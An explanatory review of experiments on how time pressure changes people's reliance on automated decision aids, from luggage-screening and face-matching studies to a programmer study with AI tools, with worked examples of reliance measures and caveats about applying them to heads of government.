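# Time pressure and reliance on automated decision aids: what the experiments show and how far they apply to heads of government

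## What do these experiments vary, and what do they measure?

A decision aid recommends an answer or an action, and a person makes the final decision. Examples include software that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray for a radiologist and a planning tool that suggests which missile to assign to which target. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined since at least the 1990s what people do when such an aid is wrong. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers give people an automated recommendation, vary how long they have to decide, and record whether they follow it.

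The results matter outside the laboratory because some of the decisions where bad advice would do the most harm are also made in a hurry. An extreme case is a head of government who has minutes to respond to a reported attack and whose briefing includes a machine's assessment. Whether an experiment with students applies to that person depends first on what the researchers varied and what they measured, and studies of time pressure differ a good deal on both.

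### One trial from start to finish

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used a task that resembles airport luggage screening. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine numbers. Each aided trial began with a coloured cue, red for "threat" or green for "no threat". The grid appeared two seconds later and stayed on the screen for two seconds. The student clicked a button to say whether the target was there, rated their confidence, and then learned whether the answer was right. Students gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for an error, and the points counted towards a cash lottery.

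In most of the experiments on time pressure, participants get some evidence (the grid), a recommendation (the cue) and a limited amount of time, and they make a final decision. The researchers know the correct answer to every case, so they can score the person and the aid separately. They also choose the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases in which its recommendation is correct. In the luggage task, between 75% and 95% of the cues of a given colour were correct, depending on the group.

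Time pressure is a limit on viewing, checking or answering that is shorter than the time people would take if left alone. To measure its effect, a researcher has to run the same trials with a looser limit as well, such as six seconds, and compare the results. This experiment gave every student the same two seconds, so it did not test the effect of time pressure.

Experiments also vary in when people see the advice. In a one-step trial, the person sees the evidence and the advice and answers once. In a two-step trial, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use advice from AI systems and found that 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. Researchers who add time pressure to a two-step trial must choose which answer to hurry. This choice matters because people who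 had to rush their first answer start from a worse guess, so they have more reason to take the advice, even if they then have plenty of time to consider it.

### Four ways to make people hurry

The most familiar method is a response deadline. The person must answer within, for example, ten seconds. The evidence stays in view, and they can divide the time between the evidence and the advice as they like. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe an earlier experiment in which late answers became more common as the limit tightened, and all of them came from one subgroup of participants. If researchers discard late answers, they may lose the slowest people in the hurried condition, who may also be the most careful.

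Showing the evidence only briefly works differently. The image vanishes after a moment, which limits what the person can see, but they can take as long as they want to answer. This can also make it more reasonable to follow the aid, because someone who only glimpsed an X-ray has weak evidence of their own, and a fairly reliable recommendation may well be a better guide.

Researchers can also change the orders during the task. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an experiment on planning missile strikes, altered the time requirements towards the end of the mission. This is closer to how a crisis unfolds, but it gives planners a new problem as well as time pressure, so if they use the aid more often after the change, either could be the reason.

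Finally, the researcher can keep the total time the same and add work, through a second task or more cases per minute. No single decision has a time limit, but people have to ration their attention. They may keep up their performance on the main task by neglecting the second, so the researcher has to measure performance on both.

### The limit and the stress

In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello distinguish time constraints, which are deadlines set externally or by the person, from stress, which is a state of the person. They compare three models of how people perceive the pressure a deadline creates, based on a ratio, a difference or a relative difference. The choice of model matters because equal shortfalls can feel different. A job that needs twenty seconds and gets ten is ten seconds short, and so is a job that needs an hour and gets ten seconds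 less, but hardly anyone would feel equally rushed in both.

Maule and Summers describe a study in which people working to a deadline felt more energetic as well as more anxious. They give two common explanations for why performance tends to drop under time pressure: stress distracts people, and watching the clock uses up some of the attention that the task needs. Both would add to the effect of having less time to look at things.

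People can feel time pressure even without a time limit. Sussman and Sekuler (2022), in *Feeling rushed?*, studied perceived time pressure that people generate themselves, and linked it to stress and to changes in executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan and control what they do. The same time limit can also put more pressure on some people than on others. Summers and Maule (2020), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Managerial Decision Making*, propose a model in which people's appraisal of a time demand may also depend on the task, what else they have to deal with, and whether they have made that type of decision before.

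Most laboratory studies of time pressure do not separate the effect of having less time from the effect of feeling pressed. They ask people how pressed they felt, mainly to confirm that the deadline had put them under pressure. So when people in a hurry follow an aid more often, the experiment usually does not show whether they had too little time to examine the evidence or were too rattled to use the time they had.

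### What people do when time runs short

Psychologists' standard account of behaviour under a deadline draws on Miller's 1960 work on information overload. It has three classic responses:

- *Acceleration*: people do everything they would have done anyway, only faster.
- *Selection*: people give some information more attention than the rest.
- *Omission*: people leave some information out altogether.

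Maule and Summers treat selection and omission as a single response, which they call filtering. That is reasonable for a choice between apartments. With an aid, selection can occur without omission, since an operator who studies one instrument closely may still glance at the others or may never look at them. Maule and Summers also report a negative correlation between filtering and acceleration, which suggests that people tend towards one or the other. They mention a couple of other responses, including falling back on habit and ignoring the deadline.

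The information people select under time pressure seems to depend on what they think is important. In some studies, they concentrated on negative information about their options, and in others they did the opposite. Maule and Summers attributed the difference to which kind of information mattered more in each task.

A decision aid complicates the classic account because its recommendation is itself a piece of information, and usually the quickest one to read. A person who filters may keep the recommendation and ignore the evidence. Taken far enough, this becomes *uncritical acceptance*, which means following both right and wrong advice more often, with no better ability to tell them apart. Or the person may turn to *selective checking*, which means accepting most recommendations and spending the little time available on the cases or items where the advice is most likely to be wrong, or would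 do the most harm if wrong. Both are forms of filtering, so the classic account does not predict which of them a deadline will produce.

### What researchers count

The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of final decisions that match the aid's recommendation. It overstates the aid's influence because it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without help. *Switching* excludes those cases by measuring the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the aid's answer, which requires a two-step trial. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether following the advice was a good idea, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

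Error counts take into account whether the person was right. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, as when the software marks healthy tissue and the doctor orders a biopsy. An *omission error* is missing something because the aid did not flag it. Some researchers let the aid fail many times and count the cases in which people err, while others let it fail once and count the people who err. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a single failure. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, and after a long run of correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked on the same fault without an aid, 13 diagnosed it correctly, so the fault itself is unlikely to explain the errors. A single failure resembles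 a rare failure in real use because it follows a period of good experience with the aid, but it yields only one data point per person.

A two-step trial lets researchers measure reliance more finely, using two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the aid's answer when they were wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the aid was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the 22 studies they reviewed used these two rates.

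When the answer is a number, such as a distance or a probability, people can move part of the way, and researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 200 kilometres, gets an estimate of 300 from the aid and settles on 230 has moved 30 of the 100 kilometres towards the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. Whether a high weight is good depends on the quality of the advice.

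#### Alarms

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to aids that either raise an alarm or stay silent. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is not acting when the aid is silent. A driver who brakes at every collision warning shows compliance, and one who stops checking the mirror because no warning has come shows reliance. Most other research uses "reliance" more broadly, to mean letting the aid's output determine one's decision.

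Wiczorek and colleagues measured both with signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people can see a target from how readily they report one. The readiness is a threshold *c*, computed from the hit rate (targets reported when present) and the false-alarm rate (targets reported when absent):

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a lower *c* means the person reports threats more readily. Compliance is *c* without any aid minus *c* after a red cue. Reliance is *c* after a green cue (which stands in for silence) minus *c* without any aid. A value of zero means the cue changed nothing. The students also did 80 trials with no cue, because without that baseline a researcher cannot tell a person who obeys alarms from a person who reports threats readily with or without one.

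#### Checking, and getting it right

*Verification* is looking at the underlying evidence to test whether the advice is right. Researchers can log it if the display hides the evidence until the participant asks for it. In the life-support task, each reading appeared for ten seconds after a mouse click. Manzey and colleagues could therefore record how long people took before ordering a repair, what share of the relevant readings they opened, and what share they opened of the readings strictly necessary to test the diagnosis. Opening a reading was a weak sign of verification. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading. This matters for studies of time pressure because a person in a hurry may open every reading and take in none of them.

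*Aided accuracy* is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct when they have the aid. It has to be compared with the accuracy of both the person alone and the aid alone, because people can improve with an aid and still do worse than they would have by copying it, as the students in the luggage task did.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right on 90 of them. Because each question has only two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice always gets the right answer.

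With ample time, the person follows 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. That gives 72 correct answers from the 90 good recommendations and 5 from the 10 bad ones, 77 in all. In a hurry, the person might follow 95% of all the advice, which is uncritical acceptance, and score 85.5 + 0.5 = 86. Or they might follow 95% of the right advice but still only 50% of the wrong advice, as successful selective checking would allow, and score 85.5 + 5 = 90.5. The table repeats these three patterns for an aid that is right in only 60 cases.

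| Pattern | Agreement, aid right in 90 | Score, aid right in 90 | Agreement, aid right in 60 | Score, aid right in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time: follows 80% of right, 50% of wrong | 77 | 77 | 68 | 68 |
| Hurry: follows 95% of both | 95 | 86 | 95 | 59 |
| Hurry: follows 95% of right, 50% of wrong | 90.5 | 90.5 | 77 | 77 |

(Agreement and score coincide in two of the rows only because a person who follows half of the wrong advice gains as many correct answers from it as they lose.)

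Agreement rises under time pressure in both versions and with both aids, so a finding that hurried people agreed with the aid more often would fit uncritical acceptance and selective checking equally well. The size of the rise does not distinguish them either. Someone who followed 90.5% of all advice, whether good or bad, would agree with the better aid exactly as often as the selective checker, but would score 82.4 instead of 90.5.

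Accuracy alone can also mislead. With the aid that is right in 90 cases, the uncritical person is nine points more accurate in a hurry than with time to spare, because without the hurry they rejected a lot of good advice. With the weaker aid, the same habit makes them nine points less accurate. An experiment with a very reliable aid can therefore make hurry look harmless, or even helpful, when the person has lost all ability to tell good advice from bad.

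Researchers can distinguish the two patterns by reporting both how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Even then, the 95-and-50 pattern shows only that the person was better at telling good advice from bad, and selective checking is not the only possible explanation. If the aid happened to fail on easy questions, a hurried person might catch half of its errors at a glance. To show that the person checked selectively, a researcher also needs a record of how they spent their time.

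## Do people follow automated advice more often when time is short?

The idea that people follow automated advice more often when time is short comes in large part from a series of experiments by Stephen Rice and several co-authors, which began with a conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). Their participants searched simulated drone images for a target while an aid indicated whether one was there. Some participants had much less time than others to weigh the aid's answer against what they could see.

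Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the time limit and the reliability of the aid. Participants depended on the aid more when they had less time. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but reduced it when the aid was poor.

The researchers think people can do better with less time because those with plenty of time overrule a good aid too often. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and were less accurate than the aid alone. People in a hurry tended to follow the aid's advice and were at least as accurate as the aid.

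A good aid is harder to improve on than it may seem. An aid that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. A person answering yes-or-no questions will therefore do better than the aid only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. Even someone who catches every error does worse than the aid if they also reject more than about 5% of its right recommendations. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5.

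Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be used to help people who rely too little on highly reliable systems to rely on them more. That would be safe only if someone knew in advance that the system was highly reliable for the cases at hand.

### When can a deadline raise accuracy?

A simple formula helps to make sense of these results. Suppose a person forms their own answer to a yes-or-no question and then sees the aid's answer. When the two disagree, the person gives way in a share *f* of cases, and is no more likely to give way when the aid is right than when it is wrong. Then:

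aided accuracy = f × aid's accuracy + (1 − f) × person's own accuracy

A deadline lowers the person's own accuracy, because they see less. It may also raise f, how often they follow the aid. In this formula, a hurried person can become more accurate only if f rises and the aid is more accurate than they are on their own.

In an invented example, a person working alone is right 85% of the time, but only 75% of the time in a hurry. They have an aid that is right 95% of the time. With ample time, they follow it in 40% of disagreements, which makes them 89% accurate. If they follow it just as often in a hurry, their accuracy falls to 83%, but if they follow it in 90% of disagreements, their accuracy rises to 93%. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, following it in 90% of disagreements lowers their accuracy in a hurry from the 75% they would achieve alone to 61.5%. Rice and colleagues found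 this pattern.

By this formula, people who become more accurate in a hurry have probably deferred more to the aid, although they may instead have become better at picking out bad advice, which the formula leaves out. If they become less accurate, they may have deferred more to a poor aid or simply seen less. So the benefit that Rice and colleagues found with a good aid is better evidence of increased reliance than the harm they found with a poor one.

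### The habit of following

In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University did the target-detection task in two sessions with a 95% reliable aid. Each session was either hurried or unhurried, which made four groups. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again, and they kept complying with the aid when they had more time to overrule it.

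The researchers concluded that the students had learned that complying worked well. That seems plausible, but it also means the extra time helped them little or not at all. Someone who used the extra time to study the images should have caught a few more of the aid's errors, although an aid that errs on 5 trials in 100 makes few errors to catch. The groups were also small (18 students each, if they were equal), so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

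The result makes training people with deadlines look both more effective and more dangerous. These students had a good aid throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have stopped following it if it had become less reliable after the first session.

Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Following the aid under time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. They also suggested, more strongly, that the habit helps only with hard targets. Both claims make sense, because a person can find an obvious target about as well as the aid can and so gains little by deferring to it.

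### Two experiments with luggage

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, looked for the same benefit in a luggage-screening task and did not find it. Every participant inspected X-ray images under two time limits, 4.5 and 9 seconds per image. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable aid, and others had an aid of low reliability. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in Experiment 1, and between the inspection and the final decision in Experiment 2.

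In Experiment 1, time pressure made people perform worse whether or not they had an aid. In Experiment 2, it made only those without an aid perform worse, and it did not improve performance for those with one. In most conditions, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone.

That last finding supports half of Rice's claim. People do seem to underuse good advice, but the participants in these experiments still did so when time was short.

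Later papers cite this study as evidence both that hurried people rely more on automation and that they rely less. The findings above are about performance, though, and don't directly support either claim. Experiment 1 counts against a large increase in reliance, because if hurried people had handed many more decisions to a highly reliable aid, they should have lost less accuracy than people with no aid.

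Experiment 2 is harder to interpret. The aid protected people from the effect of the deadline, possibly because they deferred to it more when rushed. But it would give some protection even if they deferred equally often at both speeds. The invented person above, who gives way to the aid in 40% of disagreements at either speed, loses 10 points of accuracy under the deadline without the aid but only 6 with it.

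Different measures of reliance would also lead to different conclusions about that person. They make more mistakes in a hurry, so they initially disagree with the aid more often. If their errors are unrelated to the aid's, they switch to its answer on 11% of all trials, up from about 7%, but their final answers match the aid's on about 84% of trials, down from about 89%. A researcher who counted switches would report more reliance and one who counted agreement would report less, even though the person was as willing to give way to the aid as before.

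Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. This is possibly because people who have already inspected an image can use the advice to settle their doubts, while people who see the advice first spend their few seconds checking it. However, the two orders were tested in separate experiments, so the difference may not be due to order alone.

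### What hurried screeners did with the image

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how much of each image people looked at. Participants saw the whole X-ray for a fifth of a second. The image then went grey, and they had to move a small window over it with the mouse to see what was underneath. They had either 5 or 10 seconds per image. The final sample was 45 novices, who each judged 240 images, half of them with an aid that was right 85% of the time.

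Participants with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of the images, and those with 5 seconds on 83.7%. People did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). When a bag contained no weapon, they ended their search earlier if they had the aid, so they were using its advice to save effort. But the researchers found no sign that people relied on the aid more under the shorter limit, since its effect did not differ reliably between the two time limits on any measure.

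The hurried participants instead changed how they searched. They moved the window faster and, in bags without a weapon, uncovered less of the image before answering. The researchers had placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. Hurried participants were 4.8 percentage points better at detecting weapons in that quarter than elsewhere, while participants with 10 seconds detected them equally well in both areas.

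The aid was right 85% of the time and hurried participants were right 83.7% of the time, so copying the aid would hardly have raised their overall score. Rieger and colleagues therefore think it made sense for them not to depend on it too much. That reasoning holds for overall accuracy, but less well for finding weapons. In each block of 60 images, the aid missed one of the 30 weapons and raised eight false alarms. Hurried participants, averaged over trials with and without the aid, missed about 16% of the weapons. A screener who cared more about missed weapons than about false alarms would have had good reason to follow the aid's warnings more often.

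There are also two reasons to be careful with this null result. The researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon", so some of the extra misses under time pressure may have been late answers. They also excluded three participants from the 5-second group who, in the second half of the experiment, either did not respond or answered without uncovering any of the image. Someone who answers without looking may be bored or, if they have an aid, relying on it completely, so these exclusions could hide some of the reliance the researchers were looking for.

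### Why do the results disagree?

| Experiment | Time limits | Aid | Effect of time pressure on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Much harsher than in the luggage tasks, according to Rieger and colleagues | High or low reliability | Rose with the good aid, fell with the poor one |
| Rieger and Manzey, Experiment 1 | 4.5 v 9 seconds | High or low reliability, advice first | Fell with and without the aid |
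| Rieger and Manzey, Experiment 2 | 4.5 v 9 seconds | High or low reliability, advice after inspection | Fell only without the aid |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 v 10 seconds | 85% reliable, advice first | Fell with and without the aid |

**Aid reliability** determined whether a deadline helped or harmed in the Rice experiments. It could also explain why the mouse-window experiment found no benefit, since the aid there was no better than an unhurried person. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Rieger and Manzey used a highly reliable aid and still found no benefit.

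The order of advice doesn't explain the disagreement either. Rieger and Manzey tried both orders, and neither improved accuracy. The order does seem to affect how much accuracy people lose when they are in a hurry.

**The severity of the deadline** is a more likely explanation. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own 5-second limit was fairly mild. Participants who had 10 seconds took an average of about 3 seconds to answer correctly when there was a weapon and about 6.5 seconds when there wasn't, so the shorter limit mainly interrupted searches of harmless bags. Under a harsh enough deadline, people see almost nothing and have to choose between the aid's answer and a guess. If they always take the aid's answer, they become exactly as accurate as the aid, which is an improvement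 if they did worse than the aid when they had more time.

Even milder time limits can make people use automated advice less accurately. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

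**Task difficulty** probably matters for a similar reason, because it also affects how much people can see for themselves. The evidence is more direct here, since Tunstall and Rice varied difficulty within one experiment. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classifying shapes were also more likely to seek automated help on difficult trials, and the help influenced them more, although the study did not vary time pressure. Difficulty may also matter when people match faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found a significant effect of time pressure only after they replaced an easy test with a harder one.

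The most likely explanation is that Rice's participants were less sure of their own judgement when weighing it against the aid's, because their deadline was harsher, their targets were harder to find, or both. Comparing these experiments can't separate the two causes, because the experiments also used different images, aids and participants. A direct test would use one task and vary both the deadline and the difficulty, with a highly reliable aid throughout.

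If this explanation is right, the Rice results reveal less about people's attitude to machines than they seem to. They don't show that people in a hurry would also follow a good aid when they had useful evidence of their own.

### Stress without a deadline

Anxiety about a deadline might make people defer to a machine even when they have enough time. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tested this in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* by putting people under stress without limiting their time. Their 80 participants at the Naval Postgraduate School in California had an average age of 32, and 75 of them were on active military duty.

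Half of the participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard 15-minute procedure that makes people feel judged and not in control. The others went through a non-stressful version of the same length. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol and scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose only in the stressed group.

Everyone then did 100 trials in which they predicted the next number in a sequence (1, 2 or 3). They gave an answer, saw the answer of an "AI partner", and made a final choice. The researchers told them that both of their AI partners were about 90% reliable, but one was only 60% reliable. Participants earned $0.40 for each correct answer, but only half of them knew about the payment during the task. To measure reliance, the researchers looked at whether participants switched from their first answer.

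Participants relied more on the more reliable AI. Stress had no significant effect on reliance across the whole sample. The paper's abstract reports that stress affected reliance on the more reliable AI, but this result comes from a separate analysis of the 63 men. Among the small subgroup of men who didn't know about the money, those under high stress relied on that AI less than those under low stress, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Stressed participants reported more trust in the AI partners overall, but they didn't follow them significantly more often.

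This suggests that stress alone doesn't have the effect that Rice and his co-authors found with a deadline, but the evidence isn't strong. Because of COVID closures, the researchers recruited fewer people than planned, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The stressful procedure also ended before the task began, whereas a deadline renews the stress with every decision.

Participants in the experiment also generally took longer to reject the AI's answer than to accept it. If overruling an aid takes more time than agreeing with it, a short deadline will prevent some decisions to overrule, even if the person is calm. McGuire and Bernkopf did not test this explanation, and participants may have been slow on those trials because they found them difficult.

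### One hour or four

Most of these deadlines are seconds long, and the aids give one-word answers. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people using modern AI tools under much longer time limits. They recruited 40 experienced freelance programmers to build web applications, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four hours. The programmers could use any AI tools they liked, and most used Claude or ChatGPT.

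The "offloading score" is a new measure of reliance. The researchers recorded the programmers' screens, mouse movements and keystrokes, and used software to divide the work into steps. A language model, GPT-5.2, then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed to do the same work without AI. The score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (estimated steps without AI − actual steps) ÷ estimated steps without AI

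If someone finishes in 150 steps and would have needed 250 without AI, their score is 0.4.

The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Programmers in the one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly in a larger share of their interactions with it (25.6% against 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%). This suggests that people with less time gave the AI more of the work and changed less of what it produced.

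The researchers' comparison measures gave less clear results. AI produced 15.2% of the code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The two groups also reported almost the same mental workload, so it isn't obvious how pressed the one-hour group felt. By a simpler count, AI was involved in 16.4% of the steps in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group, which was a significant difference (p = 0.03). This count doesn't depend on guessing how someone would have worked without AI, although GPT-5.2 still had to identify which steps involved AI.

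Handing work to a tool also differs from accepting its recommendations. Like the strike planners in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, who used their automation more often under time pressure, the programmers may have used the AI more without becoming less critical of it. The researchers did not set a known error rate for the AI, so the offloading score can't show whether hurried programmers accepted more of its mistakes.

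The researchers took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, which is the biggest difficulty in using this study as evidence that it does. They wanted to show that their new score measures reliance, and reasoned that a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. When it was, they counted this as evidence for the score. But someone who doubts that time pressure increases reliance can't use the same result as proof, because they would first need to know that the score measures reliance.

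The argument is only partly circular, because Padmakumar and colleagues also checked the score in other ways. For example, human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible. The differences in how programmers used the AI's output are also informative in themselves. But the researchers call the evidence for the assumed effect "robust", citing Rice and colleagues among others, and do not cite Rieger and Manzey's experiments, which give reason to doubt the effect.

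## Do people in a hurry stop checking, or do they choose what to check?

People in a hurry look at less of the available information, whether or not they have an aid. There is much less evidence that they focus their remaining checks on the cases where the aid is most likely to be wrong, partly because few experiments gave participants any way to tell which cases those were.

Researchers can better judge whether a hurried person has become less critical of an aid if they record the answer the person gave before seeing its advice and what the person looked at before accepting it.

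### Faces on a timer

In their face-matching experiment, Hua and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after they saw the advice. They recruited 129 US residents online, aged 18 to 73, for a task like checking passports. Each participant judged whether each of 78 pairs of faces showed the same person or two different people. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10.

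After the faces disappeared, the participant picked one of six answers, from "definitely same" to "definitely different". They then saw their answer next to one from a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer. They had no time limit for either answer, but they never saw the faces again.

In earlier studies, people with no time limit took about 5 or 6 seconds to judge a pair. So a limit of 2 seconds was tight, 5 seconds was close to normal, and 10 seconds was generous.

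The simulated system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3%), and the researchers told participants so. They took the answers of a real neural network, which had judged every pair correctly, and reversed them on six pairs that were relatively hard for it to classify. Each viewing time included two of these errors.

The system's advice made participants more accurate at all three viewing times, and it helped significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. Participants changed their answer on 17.73% of pairs after seeing them for 2 seconds, 16.96% after 5 seconds and 14.79% after 10 seconds. The rates at 2 and 5 seconds were significantly higher than the rate at 10 seconds, but not significantly different from each other.

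Hua and colleagues' first experiment, which used the easier face test, found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant despite a large sample. They think participants did so well on their own that the aid had little room to help. That is plausible, and they registered their plans for both experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Still, only one of the two experiments gave a clear result.

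### More switching, or more mistakes?

Hua and colleagues note that hurried participants had more opportunity to switch to the system's answer, because their own first answers were less accurate and so differed from it more often. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The first and last rows of the table are calculated from those averages, and the researchers do not report them.

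| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers wrong | 37.2% | 34.5% | 32.4% |
| Final answers wrong | 22.4% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Answers changed | 17.73% | 16.96% | 14.79% |
| Changes per 100 wrong first answers | 48 | 49 | 46 |

People switched almost as often with 10 seconds as with 2, relative to the number of mistakes they had made. If they had switched at the same rate relative to mistakes with 2 seconds as they did with 10, they would have changed about 17.0% of their answers. So the extra mistakes account for roughly three-quarters of the rise from 14.8% with 10 seconds to 17.7% with 2.

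The formula for aided accuracy used earlier gives similar estimates, with people giving way to the aid in about 50% of disagreements at 2 seconds, 51% at 5 and 49% at 10.

The title *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* is therefore accurate if reliance means how often people switch, but much less clearly so if it means how willing they are to give way when they disagree with the aid. On these figures, people in a hurry switched more often mostly because they made more mistakes, while their willingness to give way stayed fairly steady.

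This arithmetic uses group averages, so its margin of error is unknown, and a small increase in willingness could be real. It also counts mistakes that the participant and the system both made, where the participant had no reason to switch. Hua and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could do the calculation properly by including only the pairs on which a participant and the system disagreed.

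### When the system was wrong

The researchers predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's errors. Participants were less accurate after seeing the system's wrong advice at every viewing time, but the drop was not significantly larger when they were hurried (p = 0.290).

That result is weak evidence that haste does no harm, because each participant received wrong advice only twice at each viewing time. The trend was also in the predicted direction. Hua and colleagues calculated that wrong advice reduced accuracy by 44.4% of its starting level at 2 seconds and 45.3% at 5 seconds, but by only 31.1% at 10 seconds.

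These relative figures are probably more informative than the significance test, which compared falls in percentage points. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who starts with the right answer. If fewer hurried people start with the right answer, the same fall in percentage points means that a larger share of those who had it gave it up.

The system's errors were also hard to catch. The size of the fall suggests that people judged only about 45% of these pairs correctly before they saw the advice, compared with 65% of all pairs. If the system had failed on pairs people find easy, they would have had a better chance of overruling it, even after a two-second look.

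### Unsure, or well advised?

Participants saw only the word "same" or "different" from the system, with no reasons and no indication of how certain the answer was, so they had little except their own confidence to judge its advice by. The next table shows how often they switched to the system's answer, by how confident they were at first. The last column is again a rough calculation from the published figures.

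| First answer | First answers right | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Switches per 100 wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 57.1% | 30% | 33% | 70 |
| "Probably" | 63.2% | 16% | 15.4% | 43 |
| "Definitely" | 73.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 25 |

The two middle columns understate how well people told good advice from bad. At each level of confidence, they show people switching to wrong advice about as often as to right advice. But the researchers calculated these percentages from all the pairs at that level, including those on which the participant and the system already agreed and no switch was possible. Agreement was more common when the system was right, so including those pairs lowers the rate of switching to right advice more than the rate of switching to wrong advice.

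Counting only disagreements gives a slightly better picture of people's judgement. When the system was right and the participant had started out wrong, participants gave way in 1,513 of roughly 3,100 cases, or about half. When the system was wrong and the participant had started out right, they gave way in 138 of roughly 350 cases, or about four in ten.

People followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but their confidence in their own answers made a much bigger difference. Confidence could also explain part of the small advantage for right advice, because people tend to be surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Someone who changes their answer only when unsure will therefore keep more right answers than wrong ones without assessing the advice at all. This fits with the finding in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that an aid influenced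 people more on difficult trials.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they should rely on their own answers, although it is sensible to defer to the system when unsure. Even when they said "definitely", their first answers were right only 73.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the system. They would have done better to accept its answer every time, and the researchers had told them enough to work that out.

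This experiment can't show whether people check selectively, because the faces were no longer visible when the advice appeared. Participants could choose which advice to accept, but they couldn't look at the faces again to check it.

### Searching less and searching selectively

Recording what people uncover shows their checking more directly, but researchers still have to tell searching less from searching selectively. A screener who stops halfway through every bag searches less but no more selectively than before, while one who skips some bags and checks others twice is searching selectively and may not be searching less overall.

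The 2021 luggage experiment with the mouse window is relevant to both possibilities. The deadline and the aid each shortened searches of harmless bags, but the aid's effect was not reliably larger when time was short. Rieger and colleagues found that participants uncovered, on average, 47.2% of the image when the bag contained no weapon and 27.2% when it did. This gap was 22.7 percentage points with 10 seconds but 16.8 with 5, and 22.0 points without the aid but 18.0 with it. When there was a weapon, the 5-second group uncovered about as much of the image as the others.

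Hurried participants do not seem to have simply copied the aid, either. The aid was prone to false alarms, warning of a weapon in 37 of every 60 bags when only 30 contained one, so people who copied it would have reported weapons more readily. The hurried group reported them less readily, with a threshold *c* of −0.05, compared with −0.24 for the group with 10 seconds. Some of this difference may reflect the rule that a late answer counted as "no weapon".

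#### Choosing where to look

The best sign in this experiment that hurried people chose what to check is that only they were better at detecting weapons in the quarter of the image most likely to contain one. Rieger and colleagues suggest that time pressure led people to use a shortcut, searching the most likely place first.

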